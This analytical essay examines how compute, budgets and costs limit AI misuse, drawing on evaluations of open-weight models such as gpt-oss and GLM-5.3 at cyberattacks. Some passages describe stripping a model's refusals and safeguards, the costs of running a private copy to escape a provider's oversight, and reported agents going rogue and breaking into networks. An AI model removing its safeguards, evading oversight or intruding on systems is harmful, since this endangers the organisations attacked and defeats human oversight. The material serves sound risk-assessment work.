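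It also matters whether the supply of hardware grows faster than the need for it shrinks. Either change brings a task within reach, but a government can slow the growth in supply by restricting chips, while it has much less influence over the efficiency of new models. Suppose the compute an actor can get grows by a factor of $g$ a year and the compute a task needs shrinks by a factor of $e$. For an actor who is short by a factor of $S$, the wait in years becomes:

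$$t = \frac{\ln S}{\ln g + \ln e}$$

Suppose an actor has a hundredth of the compute a task needs and doubles their supply every year. If the need shrinks threefold a year, they wait 2.6 years, and a ban that froze their supply would extend the wait to 4.2 years. If the need shrinks tenfold a year, the same ban extends the wait only from 1.5 years to 2.0.

| View | Compute a damaging act needs | Use of other people's hardware | Supply and need |
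|---|---|---|---|
| Compute caps misuse | More than the actor can get | Impossible, or too small in scale to matter | The need must grow at least as fast as the actor's supply |
| Hardware only delays misuse | More than the actor can get today | Possible or not, but it shortens the wait | Together they close the gap within a foreseeable time |
| Most misuse needs too little compute | Less than the actor already has | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |
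| The real limits lie outside the computer | Any amount | Makes no difference | Makes no difference, unless better models remove an outside step |

Hardware limits cap misuse only under a strict condition, though it may hold for an offender who insists on running each year's best model. The views conflict only when they concern the same harm. A person can consistently believe that hardware limits cap mass surveillance but do nothing to prevent phishing.

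Assessors seldom ask these questions directly. They usually want to know how dangerous a particular model is or how well a company should guard it. To answer either question, they have to assume something about the attacker's resources.

### What an attacker can spend

The best-known scale of attackers comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues), which examines how well a developer must protect its weights against different thieves. The report defines five levels of "operational capacity" and matches them to five levels of security. Each level of capacity is defined by the number and skill of the people, the time they spend, their budget, and the infrastructure and access they start with. An operation at the top level is roughly comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. It has a budget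 of up to $1 billion and can draw on a state's resources.

These levels describe the theft of a model, and a thief still has to pay to run it. The table converts four budgets into numbers of chips, at $2 per chip per hour. The smaller budgets are illustrative, and the largest is the limit for RAND's top level.

| Budget | Chip-hours | Sixteen chips for | A thousand chips for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 500 | 31 hours | 30 minutes |
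| $10,000 | 5,000 | 13 days | 5 hours |
| $1 million | 500,000 | 3.6 years | 3 weeks |
| $1 billion | 500 million | More than 3,000 years | 57 years |

Sixteen chips can hold a private copy of Kimi K2, so even the smallest budget would pay for a day's use of a large model. A fleet of agents would need many more chips, and only the two largest budgets would pay to run a thousand for long.

The conversion depends on a list price, though, which attackers may not pay. Someone who rents chips with a stolen card pays nothing but loses them when the cloud company notices. Time is then the limit, and an assessor can learn very little from a budget in dollars. An offender who needs a supplier that doesn't vet its customers may pay much more than $2. A state that already owns the chips gives up only the other work it could use them for.

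RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies RAND's existing five-level scale to the theft of techniques and design knowledge, which may leak through a single conversation, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) instead considers the decision to release open weights, which attackers don't have to steal.

Developers testing their own models tend to specify the attacker more loosely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which models need extra safeguards, defines "High" biological capability as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's researchers expected most catastrophic harm from cyberattacks to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. A novice with $1 million and an expert with $1,000 would both be hard to place in this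 scheme.

### An adversary with a seven-figure budget

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, on the grounds that a determined attacker would alter it anyway. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which reports the test, assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a "7 figures USD" budget for compute. This attacker can't train a comparable model from scratch. At $2 per chip-hour, the bottom of that budget range ($1 million) buys 500,000 chip-hours.

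They first trained the larger version, which has 120 billion parameters, to comply with dangerous requests. This brought refusals close to zero without much loss of ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with open models from other developers.

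On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In simulated networks, where the model had to chain several steps of an attack, neither the altered model nor o3 succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

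The large budget may have mattered less than it appears. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool. Removing refusals is cheap, and others routinely do it to new open models. So an attacker with a few thousand dollars could probably get a good part of the improvement, if they could also give the model a browser it used well. On cyberattacks, even the large budget produced almost no gain. The model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as giving up early or managing its time badly, and more practice at break-ins didn't fix them.

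That also means the result will soon be out of date, because a better general model would not have those weaknesses, even without malicious training. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They also list ways their attack fell short of the worst case. Their training data contained no real undiscovered flaws, their agents used simple tools, and an attacker could put back the biological material OpenAI had filtered out.

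Comparing each new model only with existing ones can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each new open model is only three points more capable than the last, its developer can truthfully call the added risk small. After ten releases, the total increase is 30 points, and nobody has decided whether that total is acceptable. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend that developers look at absolute risk as well.

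### Pricing the steps of an attack

An assessor can learn little from a budget without knowing what an attack costs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to find out. They argue that AI is most dangerous where it makes an expensive step cheap, and they compare their method to measuring inflation with a basket of goods, with typical attacks in place of the goods.

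The researchers used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and Google's data on past break-ins, to choose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown flaws. They then looked for the expensive phases, or bottlenecks, in these attacks and selected tests for the skills those phases require. Finally, they ran a model on the tests to judge how much it would reduce an attacker's costs.

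To price the phases, ten offensive security experts from Google studied 13 damaging attacks since 2010, such as WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each phase, they estimated the working days and direct expenses a median Google expert would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days to dollars at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

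| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the malware or exploit) | 9 of 13 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing the data) | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
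| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

The $525,000 comes almost entirely from one case, SolarWinds. Without it, the figure drops to $16,500 and the share to 11 per cent. With only thirteen attacks, a single espionage campaign can distort the averages.

If AI made weaponization a hundred times cheaper, the formula for speeding up one step of a chain implies that an attack with these average cost shares would still cost 64 per cent as much as before. Such a saving is now plausible, since Claude Mythos Preview wrote working Windows exploits for about $2,000 each in Anthropic's 2026 study. But those exploits used flaws that Microsoft had already repaired, so they cover only part of the work whose cost the DeepMind experts estimated. On these figures, cutting the total cost tenfold would require making nearly every phase cheaper.

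The salary is also a list price. For a criminal who earns a tenth as much as a Google engineer, $206,700 of labour becomes about $20,700 while computing stays at $2,000, so AI saves far less money. Access to the skill may matter more to this attacker than the savings, because a person with cash but no contacts may be unable to hire an exploit writer at any salary. Measuring skill in dollars misses this benefit because it assumes that anyone can buy skill.

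At $500,000 each a year, the 1,000 people in RAND's top level would use up its whole $1 billion budget in two years, leaving nothing for chips. State agencies presumably pay less than Google does, so the money would last longer.

### How long the model may try

In the last stage, Rodriguez and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs. The model solved 11, including four of the 28 medium challenges and one of the 12 hard ones. It did best at avoiding detection (40 per cent solved) and worst at exploiting flaws (about 6 per cent). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities.

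The model had only 30 turns per challenge and could issue one command in each, so no model could solve a challenge that takes 40 commands. A real attacker can let the agent run all night. Anthropic's later exploit study allowed up to three million tokens for each attempt on Firefox, but that is also a limit set by the tester. A score under a fixed budget therefore gives a lower bound on what a patient attacker could do with the same model. The size of the error depends on whether more time would have helped. Assessors can find out by running the test at several budgets and checking whether the score is still rising at the largest.

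Wallace and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of $k$ attempts. They fitted a curve to the scores and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level challenges. If each attempt used three million tokens, 367 attempts would use about 1.1 billion tokens per challenge. Renting chips as fast as those in the textbook's example of a 13-billion-parameter Llama would then cost about $1,300 per challenge. By this estimate, almost anyone could afford to run a model that usually fails a challenge enough times that it would probably succeed.

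But Wallace and colleagues point out that it matters where the attempts happen. A well-funded attacker who searches published code for flaws can fail 366 times in private. On a live network, the attacker is limited by how many visible mistakes they can risk. Each failure gives the defender a chance to notice, so needing hundreds of attempts would probably deter anyone who wants to stay hidden.

In their biology tests, they had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but this didn't improve accuracy. A vote can't correct a mistake that most copies make. In a capture-the-flag challenge, one successful attempt is enough, because finding the flag confirms that it worked. This contrast supports Ord's point that extra inference helps most where someone can check the result. An assessor who caps the budget will thus understate risk more for software than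 for biology.

### From test scores to expected harm

A government can't tell from a score of 11 out of 50 how many more hospitals will be attacked. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has built models intended to fill this gap. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) begins with attack scenarios and estimates the risk of each without AI. The scenarios follow MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that real attackers have used.

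The modellers then choose indicators of AI ability, here scores on the cybersecurity benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. Experts estimate how a model with a given score would change each part of a scenario. They use a Delphi process, giving their estimates separately, then seeing the group's answers and revising their own. Language models playing experts go through a similar process. The estimates feed a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which the outcome of one step can affect the next, and a computer samples from it repeatedly. The output is the proportional increase in expected harm due to AI, along with the tactics that AI helps most.

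A much simplified version with invented numbers shows how small changes add up. Suppose the expected harm in a year is

$$H = n \times m \times p \times D$$

where $n$ is the number of criminal groups, $m$ the attacks each one attempts, $p$ the chance that an attack succeeds and $D$ the damage. Ten groups that each try 20 times, with a 2 per cent chance of success and $1 million in damage, cause $4 million of expected harm. If AI raises the groups to 12, the attempts to 30 and the chance to 3 per cent, the harm rises to $10.8 million. No single factor grew by more than half, but the total is 2.7 times as large.

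Such a model can include a hardware limit. If each group has only enough chips for 25 attempts, the harm is $9 million instead of $10.8 million, so the shortage prevents about a sixth of the harm. If the groups have chips for 100 attempts but only enough stolen passwords for 30, the hardware limit has no effect. An analyst can use the model to examine the dispute between the four views by changing one number and seeing how the result changes.

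The weakness is in the numbers that experts supply. If the estimates for three factors are each double the true value, their product is eight times the true value. Analysts can rarely check such estimates against events. In one of the few checks, forecasters expected almost twice as many people in the internet-only group to finish Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial as actually did. A panel of language models doesn't solve this, since models trained on much the same text are likely to make the same mistakes. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) addresses the same step from score to risk and also relies on expert judgement.

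Waiting for evidence hardly helps analysts estimate the risk of rare disasters. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without one is 82 per cent. At 4 per cent a year, it is still 66 per cent, so a quiet decade would barely favour one estimate over the other. Fraud and ordinary break-ins happen often enough to test estimates properly, and accurate predictions of them could give analysts some reason to trust the quantitative models.

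### Attacks without a precedent

DeepMind's basket and SaferAI's scenarios both draw on attacks that people have already carried out. This keeps them realistic, but attackers change their methods when costs change. Exploits used to be expensive, so it made sense for criminals to reuse one against many victims. If exploits become cheap, criminals can make a new one for each victim, and the old breakdown of an attack's costs will no longer be accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt in this way and plan to keep updating the basket, but they can only update it for a new kind of attack after the first one has happened.

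Some events of 2026 would have been hard to find in any such basket. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that agents built by four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) went rogue and broke into hundreds of company and government networks in Australia and the United States. The agents were already running at their developers' expense, so nobody had to steal a model or rent a server. These breaches weren't misuse by a malicious customer, but an assessment that starts from the attacker's budget would have missed them.

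In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine a failure that has not yet happened and ask what would have led to it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard, does this for a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It uses current evidence about mistakes by developers, distributors and governments to develop two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions. To count, the event must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Casper says these thresholds resemble those in some AI laws.

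Casper told Harvard Gazette that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This expectation matters most for the hardware dispute because only an open-weight model might require attackers to find their own chips, and even then another company might host it for them.

Casper also expects dangerous abilities to spread soon. He says open models stay about six months behind closed ones, so an open model as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could appear around Christmas 2026. Anyone can check that forecast within months. If it comes true, it will support the delay view on how quickly weights become available, but it won't show how many offenders can run them.

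Casper puts more weight on safeguards than on hardware. He estimates that altering an open model to remove its safeguards or sharpen its harmful skills costs from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand, and says that Hugging Face already offers 15,000 uncensored models. He thinks models at the level of Mythos 5 might be able to carry out "large-scale swarm-style attacks" on infrastructure or companies. His cost estimate doesn't include running the altered model. For $3,000, an attacker could rent sixteen chips for about four days, enough to run roughly 98 agents by the memory estimate for Kimi K2. By the same estimate, a swarm of 1,000 agents would need about 160 chips, which would cost some $55,000 a week to rent. A criminal gang could pay that, but most lone offenders couldn't.

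Casper is less certain about chemical and biological attacks, because there is less open research and there has been no major incident so far. He mentions a case in India where people consulted models about toxic compounds such as ricin. Such exchanges use very few tokens.

Terrorists may also use AI in ways that never cause a large event. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. A thousand recruits who each do modest harm would not meet Casper's threshold, and an analyst waiting for a major event would conclude that little had changed.

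Even a major attack would provide only partial evidence. Investigators could find out which model the attackers used, where it ran and what it cost, and compare this with the nine predictions. But they would learn little about people who gave up because they couldn't get enough chips, since such failed plans seldom leave a record.

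## What AI-run cyberattacks cost in computing

Cyberattacks are the form of misuse with the best evidence on how much compute a damaging act needs, because analysts can run an AI agent against a simulated network and add up the cost. They may never learn how many attackers gave up for lack of chips. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of how far two Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models and what they cost to run. The two were GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

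### A lag of four to seven months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* first tested models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, and the hardest suit an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

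The researchers also used simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking.

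AISI estimates from these results that open models lag the frontier by four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

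| Model | Run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network | Cost per task, for tasks that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

AISI paired each open model with the closed model it resembled, so the costs per task are comparable only within a pair. All the figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models on other companies' hardware and notes that the real cost of computing may differ.

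These sums are small next to the cost of skilled labour. Google DeepMind's researchers assumed that a security expert costs $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour, so 20 hours of work would cost $5,000. The GLM-5.2 run cost less than 1 per cent of that, but it didn't finish the attack. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, only closed models came close to finishing, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

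### What more tokens buy

AISI also tracked how many steps each model completed as it used tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. Then it stalled, with most of the attack left to complete. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

More money doesn't obviously solve this problem. An attacker could run V4-Pro 38 times for the price of one GLM-5.2 run, but that would help only if V4-Pro sometimes got past the difficult step by luck.

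On the short tasks, AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per task. Each open model still matched the same closed models, so giving both kinds of model a larger budget doesn't seem to close the gap. But an attacker might spend 50 million tokens on a task for which a defender allows 2.5 million, and AISI doesn't report whether an older open model could then match a newer closed one. Ord's worry about modest models with a lot of inference depends on that comparison.

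### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before a large jump in ability. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders in the programme went on to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

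Three months later, no open model was close to Mythos Preview. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can from each flaw and earns a partial score for each of 16 milestones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later scored 32 per cent in a separate CAISI test.

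On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported a score of 54.4 per cent, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2 in its own tests. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* points out that the base model hadn't changed. Z.ai had put more computing into the later stages of training, in which the model practises tasks. The improvement was in the weights, so users didn't need more inference to get it. If the new model is the same size as the old one, anyone with a server for GLM-5.2 could run GLM-5.3 on it.

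Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected security companies access during that time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai accepted it would lose control over how people used and altered the model once the weights were public. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The weights came out nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Toner's adaptation buffer was short in this case.

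By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly above Claude Mythos 5's 83.8. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. Casper's forecast of an open model as good as Mythos 5 by Christmas had therefore not yet come true.

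On another test, ExploitGym, tripling the time budget let GLM-5.3 complete only 24 per cent more tasks. It completed 105 with a two-hour budget and 130 with a six-hour one, according to MyBigPlunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. GLM-5.2 completed 29 and 39 respectively, so the newer model did far better with two hours than the older one did with six. (Z.ai adjusted the budgets for each model's speed, so they aren't actual hours.)

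Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks in six hours. If every further tripling of the budget added another 25 tasks, GLM-5.3 would need about 170 times the six-hour budget to match it. Two data points are too few to establish that trend, but they suggest that an attacker gains more by waiting for a better model than by running the current one longer.

### The outside assessments

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), CAISI called the model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks up to that point and placed it about four months behind the American frontier. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, while some of the American models in the comparison were available only to vetted users.

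Anthropic's assessment followed on 29 September. Its researchers counted only complete exploits on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent). If the attempts are independent, chance could easily explain the difference. On 100 tasks from a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

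The researchers also tried the models on more realistic work. In one session, GLM-5.3 turned previously unknown browser flaws into a working exploit in a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two known flaws to build an exploit in eight hours. Kumari reports that this second session took 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices. At $250 an hour, those 20 minutes would be worth about $83, four times as much as the computing.

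The $20.40 covers one successful run and excludes any failed attempts. If only one run in eight succeeded, roughly the larger model's rate on ExploitBench, each success would cost about $165 on average. The supervisor was also a professional who knew which flaws to choose.

Removing the model's safeguards cost Anthropic's team about $4,400, and other developers published altered versions within days of the release.

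Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has called for tighter rules on powerful models, so it has a stake in these results. But they broadly agree with the results from CAISI, which doesn't sell models.

Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 in 13 scenarios that were closer to full attacks. They were based on real incidents and required the model to choose a route, move between machines and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that the tests were not identical. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity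 concerns in new tests* reports a further result of 12 out of 12 for closed models.

The open model's lag is therefore probably longer for whole attacks than for single exploits. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was weaker at complete operations than at finding and checking flaws.

Irregular also found that some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding flaws came from code it had memorised in training. In tests on open-source programs with deliberately added flaws, memorised code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also used memorised code. GLM-5.3 may therefore do less well on a company's private software, which was not in its training data.

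### The $8,422 estimate

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* makes the case that hardware still stands in the way. It puts the weights of GLM-5.3 at 306 gigabytes, close to the 320 that the memory rule gives for the 320 billion parameters reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Sayem Ahmed, who wrote the article, allows a similar amount of memory for text in progress and assumes a server with eight H200 chips. At $3.79 per chip, the server rents for $30.32 an hour. If it produces 100 tokens a second, 100 million tokens take 278 hours, or about eleven and a half days:

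$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{100 \times 3{,}600} \times \$30.32 \approx \$8{,}422$$

Ahmed suggests that costs like this may be the biggest obstacle for a malicious user. AISI's figure for the same number of tokens on GLM-5.2 was $46, about 180 times less. Chip prices explain little of the gap, since Ahmed's method gives $4,444 even at $2 per chip-hour. Most of the gap comes from two assumptions.

One is that the server handles a single request at a time. A hundred tokens a second is a realistic speed for one user, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports 103 for GLM-5.2. Batching lets the server process many requests together. With 64 requests and one pass every 20 milliseconds, which is Pope's rule of thumb, it would generate 3,200 tokens a second and finish 100 million tokens in 8.7 hours, for $263. At the textbook's theoretical speed of 3,760 tokens a second for the 13-billion-parameter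 Llama, the cost would be $224. Neither rate is a measurement of GLM-5.3. If the real server managed only a quarter of Pope's rate, the cost would be about $1,050, still an eighth of Ahmed's figure.

Someone trying many flaws at once can fill a batch of 64, but an attacker with a single agent and a single task can't.

Ahmed's other assumption, that the model has to write all 100 million tokens, matters even for that attacker. Most of an agent's tokens are text it rereads. Whenever it issues a command, the software sends the model the whole record of the session so far, and the token count includes all of it. Suppose each command adds 500 tokens to the record, half written by the model and half returned by the program it ran. After 200 commands, the record is 100,000 tokens long and the model has written 50,000 of them. But the record averaged about 50,000 tokens over those commands, so the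 model has also read about 10 million tokens and has written only about one in every 200 counted.

A server can reuse its KV cache for text it has already processed, and hosting companies commonly charge much less for such text. This probably explains AISI's low costs. DeepSeek's $1.19 for 100 million tokens is about 1.2 cents per million, while Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens that its Large 4 model writes.

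Ahmed estimates that $20.40 buys between 100 and 300 million tokens of GLM-5.3-Flash. At 100 tokens a second, a model would write fewer than three million tokens in the eight hours of Anthropic's run. Even if GLM-5.3-Flash wrote several times faster, most of the tokens in that run must have been text it read, unless many copies were working at once.

| Assumption for 100 million tokens | Time on eight H200s | Cost at $30.32 an hour |
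|---|---|---|
| One request at a time, all tokens written (Tom's Hardware) | 11.6 days | $8,422 |
| 64 requests at once, all tokens written | 8.7 hours | $263 |
| One request at a time, one token in 200 written | 1.4 hours | $42 |

The last row leaves out the time the server spends reading new text and waiting for programs to finish. A renter pays by the hour whether or not the chips are busy, so it is simpler to start from how long the work took. Eight hours on this server cost $243, and a full day costs $728. If a private copy of GLM-5.3 runs about as fast as the hosted one, the day-long search for unknown browser flaws would have cost about that much, even with no other work sharing the server.

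### What a private copy still requires

An attacker who wants to escape Z.ai's oversight needs a private copy of the model. Based on the figures above, a single run would then cost about $200, compared with $20 on Z.ai's hosted service, which is a small extra expense for someone planning a serious crime.

Part of the premium comes from renting a larger server than the model needs. By the memory rule, four H200s have about 190 gigabytes left after loading the weights at one byte per parameter. That is enough for about 17 agents with long texts, if each needs about as much cache as estimated earlier for Kimi K2. The four chips rent for about $15 an hour. A Mac Studio desktop with 512 gigabytes could also hold the weights but would run far more slowly than a server.

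The renter also needs the skill to set the model up. CAISI set up GLM-5.2 by downloading the version with one byte per parameter from Hugging Face and running it on rented H200, B200 and B300 chips. It checked that its copy could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two tests. An attacker without that experience would need help or time to learn. The owner of the chips may also notice what the attacker is doing, unless the attacker has hijacked the machines or rented them under a false name.

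4o4 AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* summarises an argument that Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, made soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He argued that critics of open models wrongly assume a download is enough, when a user also needs compute and tools. For GLM-5.3, the compute for a few days of work is cheap. The tools and the knowledge to use them may be harder to get, since the successful experiments all involved professionals.

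A server with eight H200s rents for nearly $22,000 a month and, by the same memory estimate, has enough memory for about 66 agents working with long texts. An attacker who wanted to keep 10,000 agents running would need about 150 such servers, at $3.3 million a month. Hardware therefore still limits a criminal who wants to attack thousands of organisations at once, but it hardly limits one with a few valuable targets.

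### Black October

On 6 October, more than a month after the model's weights came out, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence of much change, although a model so cheap to run might have led to a wave of attacks. He also argued that if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents in that case, but thought they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new kind of danger. In his view, people who warned about open models had made a falsifiable prediction that was on course to fail.

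Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, describes the post and notes that Lambert admitted he had much to learn about computer security and that the real answer would take years. Blanco also points out that an attack may occur without anyone publicly linking it to a particular model. This weakens Lambert's observation that public reports mostly tie attacks to closed models, because the company that runs a closed model can see and report misuse, while nobody monitors a private copy.

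A rush of critical flaws was disclosed later that month, including some in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, and one known as PHP2Shell. Some people called it "Black October". Lambert returned to his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), published on 30 October. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, and news that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. He doesn't treat Binance as good evidence, since cryptocurrency companies have a long history of break-ins.

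Some critics told Lambert that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster. He answers with quotations from April. Rob Wiblin said on his podcast that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview reached criminals or hostile states, and Anthropic wrote that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert thinks this language was exaggerated and shaped the federal government's view of the model as a weapon. But Anthropic's wording is much weaker than Wiblin's, and a severe increase in attacks is compatible with what Lambert himself expected.

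Lambert mostly stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it. He concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for a period when the whole software industry has to change how it works, at considerable expense. But he distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down, and when he wrote, he had seen only the former.

His claim about April is harder to defend than his claim about September. When GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and had found more than 10,000 flaws. An attacker with the same model in April would have faced software in which many of those flaws were still unknown. A quiet September could mean that the danger was always small or that the head start protected defenders. Telling which is true would require knowing how many of those flaws GLM-5.3 could have found and how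 many organisations had repaired them in time.

### Flaws found and harm done

A disclosure usually means that someone has told the software's maker about a flaw, so a rise in disclosures may reflect the work of defenders. Z.ai says its models found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When it announced GLM-5.3, 53 of these were public, and Z.ai kept the rest secret while it notified the projects. As secrecy periods like this one end, the number of published flaws rises even if there have been no attacks.

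A published flaw remains dangerous until users install the repair. Lambert quotes a post on open-weight models in which Epoch AI examined this patch gap. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. The result is much like that of Anthropic's browser session, and Epoch AI doesn't sell a competing model. Lambert replies that finding the exploit is only one step, since a criminal also has to get victims to visit the site.

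| Evidence from 2026 | Stage reached | Harm to a real victim | Role of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's list of 2,436 flaws | Flaws found | None reported | Z.ai credits its GLM models |
| Browser experiments by Anthropic and Epoch AI | Working exploits | None, as these were tests | GLM-5.3 built the exploits |
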